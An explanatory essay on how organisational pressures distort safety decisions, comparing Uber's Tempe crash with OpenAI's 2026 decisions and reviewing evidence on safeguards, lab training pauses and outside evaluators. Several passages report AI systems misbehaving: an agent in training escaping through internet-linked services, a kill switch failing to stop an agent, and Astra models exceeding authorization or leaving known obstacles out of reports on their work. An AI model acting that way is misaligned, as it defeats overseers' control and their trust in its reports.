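In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biology and cyber-attack. The company called this streamlining, ahead of a stock market listing. On 18 August a spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said the leaders of this work all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. TNW added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment first. OpenAI does not dispute the new division of labour, only that it amounts to disbanding the team.

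The change came after the break-in, so it cannot have caused any of the decisions up to July. It could have affected how OpenAI handled the Medicare discovery in August, but no published evidence connects them. TNW also gives the argument for the change, which is that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them, and that experts who sit with the engineers may notice more. The worry is that these experts now work inside the teams that build the product, with no separate group whose job is to object. OpenAI's decision to slow its Astra model in early August, within weeks of the change, is some evidence against that worry, though one decision can't settle the question.

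David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, resigned after more than three years there and criticised the company in an essay in The Atlantic. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he argued that OpenAI fixes safety problems only after they appear, which practically guarantees failures. He cited the Hugging Face attack and a later case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. He wrote that he should have stayed and fought for change, but that the speed of work made this nearly impossible.

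His essay is the most direct evidence here that time pressure affected OpenAI's attitude to safety. He had seen the company from the inside and signed his name. But he describes a general habit, which doesn't show what the on-call staff were thinking on 27 June. People who resign in protest are also likely to be more critical than those who stay.

OpenAI answers in general terms in its August report, where it promises "a cautious approach" to new levels of ability and says it is still reviewing how its staff responded to the early signs. It also paused some training afterwards. Robinson's description and the company's promise may both be accurate, because a company that acts only after failures will usually act after a large one.

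Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear engineers and aviation safety experts. Uber did something similar after the crash, when it hired a manager with long experience in aviation safety to run its operational safety team. The hire was a sensible response to a missing procedure, whether or not the company had also been rushing.

### What the two records can establish about cause

Both records are better at identifying the decisions that contributed to the harm than at explaining why people made them.

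The evidence from Tempe is strong on the first point. The NTSB had video of the operator, her phone records and the car's data. An attentive operator, Volvo's braking or Uber's later software would each probably have prevented the crash, or at least made it less severe. But the crash can't be divided into percentages caused by each failure. Suppose that when a pedestrian steps out, the software, Volvo's braking and an attentive operator each fail to respond one time in ten. If all three are working and fail independently, the car hits the pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters. If Volvo's braking is switched off and the operator is distracted enough to fail one time in three, the car hits the pedestrian once in 30. Restoring the braking alone would remove 90% of that risk, and restoring the operator's attention alone would remove 70%. These shares add up to 160% because each safeguard protects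 against the failure of the others.

When pressure led Uber to remove one safeguard, the removal did more damage because the others were already weak, so the effect of any single pressure is hard to isolate. Managers who judged each change separately might have found each one tolerable.

The causal chain is less certain for OpenAI. Acting in May might have made a great difference, even if stopping the test on 27 June might have changed nothing. Nobody has run a simulation like Volvo's to test how different human decisions would have affected the outcome.

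The evidence for why people made these decisions is stronger for some pressures than for others. Reliance is well supported in Tempe by the operator's glances and the division's dependence on her. Ambiguity is well supported at OpenAI by the advice of 27 June and the company's own account of its categories. Time pressure is only plausible in both cases, because the evidence comes from anonymous sources at Uber and a former employee's general criticism of OpenAI. It is a guess that fear of blame contributed to the Medicare delay and that deference contributed to the restart. A missing procedure could explain almost every step, partly because it is easy to see afterwards which rule would have helped.

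Neither record shows what people would have decided without the pressure, so neither can prove that it distorted a decision. The closest comparison would be with similar organisations under less pressure. Cruise kept two people in its test cars, so another choice was possible at the time, but Cruise was also racing to build a self-driving car. Nobody has published how often OpenAI's responders allowed a test to continue after an alert and turned out to be right. If they did so a hundred times that spring without harm, the advice of 27 June was an ordinary judgment that went wrong once, but the case against it is much stronger if the alert was the first of its kind.

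## How can each pressure be recognised before the decision is made?

Investigators can read the emails and check the logs after an accident, but asking people before a decision whether they feel rushed, frightened or too trusting reveals little, because people rarely notice bias in themselves.

### The bias blind spot

Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, described 14 common biases to 661 American online workers, including believing something only because many other people believe it and making irrational decisions to justify an earlier one. The workers rated how prone they were to each bias on a scale from 1 to 7, and then how prone the average American was. On average they rated themselves 1.48 points lower. About 85% rated themselves lower by a margin that passed a lenient statistical test, and only one person rated themselves higher by a statistically significant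 margin.

Some of the workers may have been right, since online workers are not typical Americans. But if so, the people who claimed the biggest advantage should also have made better decisions. When 100 of the workers took six decision tests, the size of the advantage a person claimed had no clear relation to their score on any of them. A group of 100 is too small to rule out a weak link.

Scopelliti and colleagues attribute the gap to people judging others by their behaviour but themselves by introspection, which doesn't reveal bias. A manager who approved a release the night before a launch remembers weighing the evidence, but not being influenced by the launch date. He concludes that the date didn't influence him, although he would suspect that it had influenced a colleague in the same position.

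Telling people about a bias does not seem to cure it. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross found that some participants who had rated themselves better than average insisted that their ratings were objective, even after reading how a bias could have affected them. Scopelliti and colleagues found that people with a larger bias blind spot took less notice of advice when they estimated the weights of household objects. That effect was small, but it suggests that the people most convinced of their own objectivity may be the hardest to warn.

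The gap appeared for all 14 biases, so executives probably show it too, although none of these participants was deciding whether to release anything and the biases did not include hurry. An early sign is therefore most useful when someone else can see it or when it is in a dated record.

### Five pressures and their signs

| Pressure | Early signs | Question to ask | Record that answers it |
|---|---|---|---|
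| Time pressure | The launch date is older than the test plan; tests disappear from the plan while the date stays | What result would move the date? | Dated versions of the launch calendar and the test plan |
| Ambiguity | Someone rewords the pass criterion after the results arrive, or asks for another study without saying what result would be enough | Would we have made this change if the results had gone the other way? | The criterion's edit history, compared with the date of the first results |
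| Fear | Nobody objects in writing to a release that people dispute in conversation | Who disagrees, and where did they write it down? | Minutes, test notes and incident reports, read side by side |
| Institutional deference | Nobody can trace an approval, or a refusal, to a check | Who checked, what did they examine and what did they find? | The test report or legal advice behind the signature |
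| Reliance | Staff have never rehearsed a day without the system, or overrule it less and less | How would we work tomorrow if we switched it off tonight? | Drill reports, staff rotas, and override counts next to measured error rates |

All five rows rest mainly on experience from cases like those in the earlier sections. Nobody seems to have counted how often each sign appears before a good decision, so it is impossible to say how much a sign should worry anyone.

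A launch date set before the test plan is a weak sign of time pressure, because companies routinely set dates early to book advertising and train staff. Suppose time pressure distorts one release decision in five, and the date comes first in 90% of the distorted cases and 70% of the others. Seeing the date come first then raises the chance of distortion only from 20% to 24%. If unexplained cuts to the test plan occur in 50% of distorted cases and 10% of the others, seeing one raises the chance to 56%. These percentages are invented, but an unexplained cut is probably the better sign in practice too, because teams whose decisions aren't distorted are less likely to make one than to set the date early. It can still be a false alarm, since testers also drop tests that are broken or that cover the same fault as another test. A sentence in the plan giving the reason is enough to settle the matter.

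If a hospital committee has postponed the same decision at three meetings because it ran out of time, time pressure is delaying a system that nobody has assessed.

Rewording a criterion sometimes improves it, since teams often discover what a test measures only when they see the results. A team can check the new wording by applying it to systems the organisation has already judged. If the new wording would have passed a system that the team rightly rejected, it is too loose. The edit history also shows whether the team ever rewrites a criterion after a welcome result. Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 would have failed this second check, because the company went back only to the people with worrying answers.

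Silence in a meeting is the hardest sign to interpret, because the team may have settled the dispute beforehand. It is stronger evidence of pressure when another record shows the disagreement, such as a tester's notes describing a fault that is missing from the minutes. Having many written objections is not always healthy either, because an objection that names neither a fault nor a test that would settle the question may be meant to protect its writer from blame.

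False alarms about deference mostly come from poor filing. A check may have taken place under a standing approval, or its details may be secret. Timing can help identify real cases. If a 90-page report arrived at 4.40 p.m. and the director signed at 4.55, he relied on somebody else's reading of it.

The signs of reliance can mislead. Staff who have just started using a system will not have rehearsed a day without it, but they could easily go back to the old method. The override rate can fall because staff have stopped checking, but also because the program has improved or staff have learned when to trust it.

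### What surveys and near misses predict

Researchers who study workplace accidents have tested *safety climate* at length as an early sign. The term means what staff think of their organisation's safety policies, procedures and practices, and researchers measure it with a questionnaire. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) pooled 11 results from studies that surveyed groups of workers first and counted their injuries afterwards. The correlation between safety climate and later injuries was −0.24, where 0 means no relation and −1 means a better climate always goes with fewer injuries.

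A correlation of −0.24 between safety climate and injuries is a weak signal for judging one workplace. If both follow a bell curve, about 58% of workplaces in the worse half for climate will be in the worse half for injuries, compared with 42% of the others. Beus and colleagues put the correlation's likely range across settings at −0.65 to 0.18, so in some workplaces a better climate score may go with slightly more injuries. The link weakened when researchers counted injuries over a longer period, which suggests that an old survey is a poor guide.

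Past injuries also affect survey scores. Beus and colleagues found a correlation of −0.29 between past injuries and later climate, which suggests that staff judge their employer partly by the accidents they have seen. This correlation and the one between climate and later injuries are too similar, and come from too few groups, to show which effect is stronger. A young AI company may score well simply because nothing has gone wrong yet, so the survey may not warn it before its first accident.

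Staff's view of whether managers are committed to safety predicted injuries more reliably than any other topic in these questionnaires. *Workplace Safety* (2009), an earlier meta-analysis by Christian, Bradley and colleagues, found that a group's shared view was more closely linked to injuries than one person's opinion. Researchers still disagree about whether every industry should use the same questions, according to *Safety Climate and Safety Outcomes* (2019), and nobody seems to have tested such a survey at AI developers.

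The evidence from health care points the same way. Vikan, Haugen and colleagues (2023), in *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events*, reviewed 34 studies, and 76% of them linked better survey scores to less harm to patients. The studies' methods differed too much for the reviewers to pool the results. The 76% figure doesn't measure the size of the link, and it may be too high because journals are less likely to publish small studies that find no link.

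For one study in that review, Camargo and others (2012) read 9,821 patient charts from 62 American emergency departments. Departments with better climate scores did not have fewer preventable injuries to patients, but they did have more errors that someone caught in time. Since the researchers took these *near misses* from the charts, the difference cannot come only from staff being more willing to file reports.

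A high number of reported near misses can therefore be a good sign, which makes the count an unreliable warning. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, compared 148 English hospital trusts and found no relation between how many incidents staff reported and how many patients died (a correlation of −0.01). Deaths are a crude test, because about 70% of the reported incidents had harmed nobody. But reporting rates were lower where more staff said the trust punished people involved in incidents (−0.18) and higher where more said it encouraged reporting (0.26). These links are weak, but they mean that a hospital with few reports may have few incidents or may have staff who are afraid to report them. Beus and colleagues cite a government audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of American workplace injuries go unreported,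 partly because workers fear discipline.

According to slides from NEXTOR (1997), an American aviation research centre, major US airlines with more minor incidents between 1990 and early 1996 tended to have a slightly lower risk of passenger deaths (a correlation of −0.10). The correlation between serious non-fatal accidents and this risk was −0.34. Few major airlines had a fatal crash in those years, so chance could easily have produced these correlations. But between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, the rate of accidents and incidents on American domestic flights doubled, while the risk of death per flight fell by two-thirds.

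How an organisation responds to near misses may be more revealing than how many it has. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examines how airlines learn. Airlines improved after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, but near misses led to changes only when the danger looked obvious, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016). Madsen said that near misses which look harmless "might be slipping through the cracks". NASA treated damaged seals on its shuttles as harmless for years. Before a release, it is sensible to ask what changed after the last harmless failure, but whether the answer predicts trouble at an AI company is untested.

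### Warning signs in the cockpit

Airlines teach crews to watch for signs that a flight is going wrong, such as when two instruments disagree and nobody resolves it, everyone is absorbed in one problem, or the crew has drifted from standard procedure. Trainers drew much of this from accident reports, which leave out flights that landed safely. Signs that come before nearly every crash may also be common on those flights. When researchers from the University of Texas sat in on ordinary flights, they saw crews make at least one error on most of them.

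The evidence about hurry is better because it comes from comparing many flights instead of starting from a disaster. In 1999 Dale Rhoda and Margita Pawlak of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reported that pilots near Dallas-Fort Worth airport were more likely to fly through a thunderstorm if they were running more than 15 minutes late or following another plane. Someone on the ground could have known both facts before the pilot decided. The study measured risk-taking, not crashes, and it can't show that any particular pilot chose wrongly.

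Crews also have a clear warning sign. If a plane is not at the right speed and on the right path by a set height, they must abandon the landing and go round again. The Flight Safety Foundation has reported that crews do this in only about 3% of such cases. Almost all the others land safely, which teaches crews that they can ignore the rule. Recognising a sign evidently does little unless someone has to act on it, which the safeguards need to address.

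### Measuring bias in AI risk assessment

Little of this research has reached AI. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, propose replacing gut estimates of risk with 64 factors that an assessor can check. Instead of guessing how likely a program is to treat some group unfairly, for example, the assessor looks up whether anyone has tested it for bias and how often such incidents have happened before. Likelihood and impact each start at 1 out of 5 and rise by a point for each factor that applies. The assessor then calculates

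risk = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness / 5)

This would leave a record that others can audit, but the last term, the rating for controls, still depends a good deal on judgment. With likelihood and impact both at 4, raising that rating from 2 to 4 cuts the risk score from 9.6 to 3.2, and a rating of 5 makes it zero, however dangerous the system is. A manager in a hurry could get a lower score by arguing for a higher controls rating. The factors also mostly describe the system and its surroundings, such as how sensitive its data are, so they would not show that the launch date was set before the risks were assessed.

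Murphy and Matthews propose a framework for reducing bias, but it does not measure bias. They say it still needs testing in real organisations. No published work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how much real assessments of AI risk change under pressure. METR's criticism of the wording of Anthropic's staff survey comes closest, but it could not show how differently people would have answered a neutral question.

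### An invented example: six weeks at a hospital

The hospital and figures in this example are invented. Managers are deciding whether to start using a triage tool, a program that scores patients arriving in the emergency department by urgency. About 400 patients arrive each week, 40 of them urgent. During the trial, a nurse sees each score and can overrule it.

| Date | What happens | Sign |
|---|---|---|
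| 4 January | The chief executive tells the board that the tool will start on 15 February. Nobody has written a test plan. | Time pressure (weak) |
| 8 January | The project group plans a four-week trial on 1,600 patients, plus a test on the records of 200 patients over 80. The tool passes if it misses no more than 5% of urgent patients. | None |
| 11 January | The trial begins. | None |
| 27 January | The group cuts the trial to 1,200 patients so that staff training can start on 1 February. It also drops the 200 records without giving a reason. | Time pressure (strong) |
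| 31 January | The trial ends. The tool has missed nine of 120 urgent patients (7.5%), and nurses have overruled it less each week. | Reliance |
| 2 February | The group rewrites the criterion. The limit of 5% now applies to patients missed by the tool and the nurse together, which is four of 120 (3.3%). | Ambiguity |
| 5 February | The approval form says "clinical safety checked". The safety officer thinks the vendor did this, but the vendor's certificate covers only data protection. | Institutional deference |
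| 9 February | The minutes record no objections. The nurses' shift notes contain seven complaints that the tool scores elderly patients too low. | Fear |
| 11 February | A new rota moves two of the five triage nurses to other work from 15 February. Nobody has planned for a day without the tool. | Reliance |

The board meets on 12 February. The new criterion is defensible because a nurse and the tool will treat patients together. But it depends on nurses correcting the tool, and the weekly figures show that they are doing so less and less often.

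| Week of trial | Scores that nurses overruled | Urgent patients the tool missed | Of these, caught by a nurse | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 8% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4% | 3 | 0 | 3 |

In the third week, the tool and the nurses together missed three of 40 urgent patients, or 7.5%, which fails even the rewritten criterion. This could be bad luck, because a true miss rate of 3.3% would still produce three or more misses in about 15% of weeks with 40 urgent patients.

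Other signs may have innocent explanations too. The chief executive chose 15 February because the vendor's discount ends that day, and losing it is a real cost of waiting. The nurses may have thought the shift notes were the proper place to complain. Neither explanation accounts for the missing test on elderly patients, the group the nurses were worried about.

A cautious board could make the opposite mistake. Last year the hospital audited its nurses' work without the tool and found that they missed 24 of 300 urgent patients, or 8%. A board member who knows only that the tool missed 7.5% of urgent patients, above the 5% limit, would reject it, although it did about as well as the nurses did alone and the two together apparently did better. Nobody compared the 5% limit with the hospital's existing record when setting it.

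The board can use these signs to decide which records to ask for, but not to judge whether the tool is good. Running the fourth week of the trial and testing the 200 elderly patients' records would take about a week if all five nurses stay in triage. Patients would lose little by the wait because the nurses would keep using the tool, and the main cost would be losing the discount.

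## Which safeguards work against these pressures?

The board in the invented example noticed the signs with a week left to act. Pilots often notice a bad approach and land anyway, so organisations also need safeguards that don't depend on anyone feeling worried. Researchers have tested several on flight crews, surgical teams and people working with AI. AI companies have relied more on promises and outside evaluators, and 2026 was the first year in which keeping those promises required significant sacrifices.

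### Training people to speak up

Speak-up training targets fear and deference. Airlines began teaching it around 1980, after crashes in which a junior crew member had seen the danger but not pressed the point. Crews practise challenging a captain, and some airlines teach them to raise a concern twice and then act on it themselves.

In 2008 Paul O'Connor and colleagues pooled 16 evaluations of this training. They found large improvements in crews' attitudes and behaviour and a medium one in their knowledge, but too little evidence to tell whether it prevented accidents. In 2016 Ashley Hughes and colleagues pooled 129 studies of team training in health care. The gains ranged from 0.89 standard deviations for what staff learned to 0.37 for results such as patients' outcomes, which puts the average trained team ahead of about 64% of untrained ones.

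Julia Neily and colleagues compared 74 American veterans' hospitals whose surgical teams had taken such training with 34 whose teams had not. Death rates after surgery fell by 18% in the trained group and 7% in the other. But the trained hospitals started with a higher rate, 17 deaths per 1,000 operations compared with 15, and both groups ended at 14. Some of the extra improvement may have happened without the training, because unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average.

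These courses cover teamwork in general. Daniel Raemer and colleagues tested a workshop only on speaking up, with 71 practising anaesthetists in a simulated operation. Those who had taken it were no more likely to challenge a colleague than those who had not.

How the person in charge behaves may matter more than the course. In the simulated operation described earlier, far more students questioned the surgeon when he had invited their opinion (82%) than when he had discouraged questions. The study had no neutral group, so the discouragement may account for part of the gap. The gap is still large enough to change what a leader can infer from silence. In the earlier example, silence from three employees who each spoke up 30% of the time left an 8% chance of a serious fault. If each spoke up 82% of the time, that chance would be less than 0.2%.

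Speaking up also fails when the people who are warned do nothing. Robbie Miller warned Uber's managers days before the crash in Tempe, but the cars stayed on the road.

### Checklists

A checklist helps people in a hurry remember steps they already know. Alexander Arriaga and colleagues put 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated emergencies, such as a cardiac arrest during surgery. Teams missed 6% of the life-saving steps when they had a checklist for the emergency and 23% when they worked from memory.

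Results from real hospitals are less consistent. In 2009 Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues reported that a 19-item surgical checklist had cut deaths from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7% in eight hospitals around the world. They compared the same hospitals before and after the checklist was introduced, with no control group. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues reported that deaths in 101 Ontario hospitals had fallen only from 0.71% to 0.65% after the hospitals introduced checklists, a change that chance could explain. Complications hardly changed.

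The Ontario hospitals had reported almost perfect use of the checklist. One likely reason for the difference is that a nurse can complete the form without anyone stopping to talk, though Ontario's patients were also safer to begin with and had less to gain.

The equivalent failure in a decision about an AI system is an approval form marked "clinical safety checked" when nobody has checked. Each line should therefore include the name of the person who did the work and where the result is filed. A list also helps an overcautious committee, because it defines how much evidence is enough. A committee that has postponed a decision three times must then name the line that is still blank if it wants more evidence.

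### Imagining the failure in advance

In a *premortem*, a technique from the psychologist Gary Klein, the people who made a plan imagine that it has already failed and write down why. It targets fear and deference by making fault-finding the task, so nobody looks disloyal for doing it.

Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 people to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it or listed its pros and cons. This is an improvement only if they had been too confident, which the experiment couldn't establish because nobody knew whether the plan would work.

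Klein has also written that imagining that an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for it. He cited 1989 experiments by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, which compared the number and kind of reasons people gave but did not test whether those reasons were right.

The premortem is easy to run and plausible, but unproven for the decisions that matter most. It could also make a committee too cautious. Suppose a committee would release a system with a 4% chance of causing harm but not one with a 6% chance. If the true chance is 4% and a vivid session raises the committee's estimate to 6%, it will reject a system it should have released. The obvious remedy is a second round in which members imagine that they rejected the system and patients suffered as a result, but nobody seems to have tested this.

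### Answering before the machine does

People are less prone to automation bias when they must record their own answer before seeing the AI's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and similar steps in 2021 with 199 people who used AI advice to choose healthier ingredients for meals. The steps reduced how often people followed wrong advice, compared with showing them the AI's explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a manager who wants staff to like a new tool has a reason to remove such steps.

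One possible safeguard is to have people record their own answer before they see the AI's. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not take longer. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer.

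Whether it helps to have radiologists answer before they see the program's answer depends on how accurate the program is. Suppose radiologists alone are wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases and the program in 100, that their mistakes are independent, and that every question has two possible answers. If radiologists follow the program in 80% of disagreements, they make 120 errors. If answering first lowers that to 60%, they make 140. But if the program is wrong in 300 cases, the same change cuts their errors from 280 to 260. Answering first makes most sense for systems that nobody has tested locally, and a hospital might reasonably drop it once it has good figures of its own.

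A release committee could use the same method by having members write down their own risk estimates before they open the draft recommendation. This takes a few minutes and leaves a record of what people thought before the most senior person spoke.

### Promises that became expensive

An advance commitment is meant to counter ambiguity and the fear of falling behind. The organisation states which result would stop it before it has a result it wants to explain away. Medical research provides the best evidence that this changes conclusions. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit. Of 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, two did (8%). Other things also changed, including the quality of the ordinary care that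 new treatments were compared with.

Trial registration creates a public record that anyone can compare with the published paper. AI companies' promises are looser, and several were due to be fulfilled in 2026.

| Company and month | What stopped | For how long | What the company did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | *Reinforcement learning* (training by reward) for its newest deployment models | Two weeks | Shifted resources towards safety |
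| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Had agents attack its own systems, then repaired what they found |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good | Prepared GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November |
| Anthropic, November | *Pretraining*, the long first stage of training, for its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Moved staff to security and alignment |

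Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI's August pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Altman said the company had always promised to act if its models' abilities outstripped its safety work. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, welcomed the pause and argued that a delay should last as long as a lab needs to meet a reasonable standard, rather than for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. If he is right, fear of losing staff pushed OpenAI towards caution despite its fear of losing its lead.

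Restricting one model can disrupt a company less than it seems. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the share of OpenAI's processors working on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after 7 August, when the company tightened security around Astra. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. By those figures, total processor use fell by only about 2%. This makes such a restriction easier to keep, but also means that slowing work on one model does little to slow the company as a whole.

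The pause did not fix the underlying problem either. OpenAI had cut many of its training systems' links to the internet after the Hugging Face attack but kept some for logging and similar purposes, and in September an agent in training got out again. This time, the company had its own agents search for escape routes, and they found weaknesses in almost every remaining service, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October. The training systems no longer had internet access. The 11-day pause was shorter than the earlier one but probably achieved more, because OpenAI used it to look for faults nobody had reported yet.

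### GPT-6.1 Astra and the model that replaced it

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in late September is the clearest case of a company giving up a finished product. The company said the model wasn't as good as it had wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

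Seven weeks later, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. thezvi reviewed its system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On most alignment tests, the new model did about as well as the version already on sale, GPT-6 Astra. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, which sounds close to one of the faults that had stopped 6.1. It could still be much better than 6.1, since the card compares it with GPT-6 Astra instead. Without a published pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI held to its standard or relaxed it.

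Academics who welcomed the decision raised the same problem. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. He added that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault does not necessarily remove it.

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave an account of the year's delays. They wrote that OpenAI had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, which put it at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. They proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and companies would have to prove their safeguards at each new level. The levels would be measured partly by *perplexity*, which indicates how well a model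 predicts text. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published perplexity figures because they come from its internal code, and the proposal doesn't say who would enforce the limits.

### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day wait

Anthropic had announced its own training delay a few hours earlier. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Amodei would extend it if necessary. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to security, alignment and monitoring, and more than 100 others were following. Smaller research projects continued, making up some of the lost time.

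The most detailed criticism is Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. It points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its share prospectus on 26 October. *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts that the delay is real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal penalties, but considers it small compared with an earlier one. Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months in 2026, and Amodei said that this had probably used up much of a lead of several months.

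The delay created a promise that people can judge in January, though it did not fulfill an earlier one, since no rule required it. Anthropic could make the promise easier to judge by publishing now what its security and alignment must achieve before training starts.

When Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research that makes future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. The aim is to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance, and to give people time to study each model before it helps build the next.

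A fixed wait matters more as development speeds up. Suppose each model is needed to build its successor. If building one takes 180 days, a 14-day wait barely changes the pace of about two generations a year. If it takes 30 days, the same wait cuts the number from 12 generations a year to about eight, and the 60-day wait that Amodei wants in law would cut it to four. The exemption for safety research weakens the wait, because Anthropic itself decides which research qualifies. Researchers can also keep working with the previous model during the wait.

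### What the share price says about delay

Executives who fear that investors will punish a delay can look at 30 November, when Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Most of that rise may have had other causes. The index company MSCI added the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy them. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reported a rise of about 11% on the previous Friday, before the essay appeared. Besides the encryption rumours, investors were speculating about strong November revenue, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026).

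The essay contained good commercial news. Amodei wrote that Claude had sped up the company's replacement of outside software with its own, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The delay was also only partly new to careful investors, who had read about it in the prospectus.

The price was volatile anyway, rising from a low of $73.85 on 25 November to more than $123 on 3 December, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). This single data point counts a little against the idea that markets always punish caution, but an executive can't use it to estimate what a six-week delay costs.

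### Evaluators inside the company, and who pays them

An outside evaluator protects against deference and fear because she doesn't work for the people whose claims she checks. In September Anthropic promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, independent experts with access similar to employees', and OpenAI followed. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

Outside evaluators with access to a company's internal data and staff can report findings that the company might not have published itself. METR examined Anthropic's data and interviewed its staff, and reported in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic had invited METR, and OpenAI set the dates that METR and Redwood could examine after the Hugging Face attack. thezvi says the laboratories have not given evaluators the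 full access they promised, partly to protect commercial secrets.

Who appoints and pays a checker can matter a great deal. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the readings tended to fall just below the legal limit. In an experiment with 473 plants, published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors at random to a randomly chosen group of the plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and re-measured some of their results. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

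Amodei wants government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, to test and audit advanced models. The Gujarat auditors had official accreditation all along, so a licence would not be enough if developers could still choose and pay their auditors. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it still depends on them for access.

Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for years may also come to share their priorities. American regulators let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of its aircraft, including the 737 MAX, which crashed twice and killed 346 people. A 2020 congressional report described a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of the responding employees had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing employed these people, so they were less independent than an evaluator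 from METR would be. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce the risk further, though newcomers would know each system less well.

### Who should hold the rules?

A company that writes its own rules can rewrite them when they become inconvenient. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and in August, OpenAI was redrafting its framework while Astra was close to a threshold.

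Holden Karnofsky defended such revisions in advance in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), published soon before he joined Anthropic. He argued that companies' commitments were early drafts and that mature rules could take decades to develop. He suggested that critics should look at how often companies revise their rules and whether they settle the questions they had left open. This is a fair defence of revision in general, but it doesn't cover a change that benefits a model already in testing. A company could keep revising its rules as it learns, without the temptation to relax them for a current model, by applying each new version only to models whose training has not yet begun.

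Again, only the company's own word would hold it to that, so the usual reply is that law or an outside body should be in charge of the rules. Amodei says only law can ensure general compliance. He wants Congress to let the authorities block the release, training or internal use of models that pose unacceptable risks, and to leave states free to be stricter. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". A law would also bind both companies in the race described earlier.

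Laws can produce paperwork instead of safety. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for California's SB 53 separate from the policy it actually follows, and doubts that legislators could write risk-report requirements that a reluctant company couldn't game.

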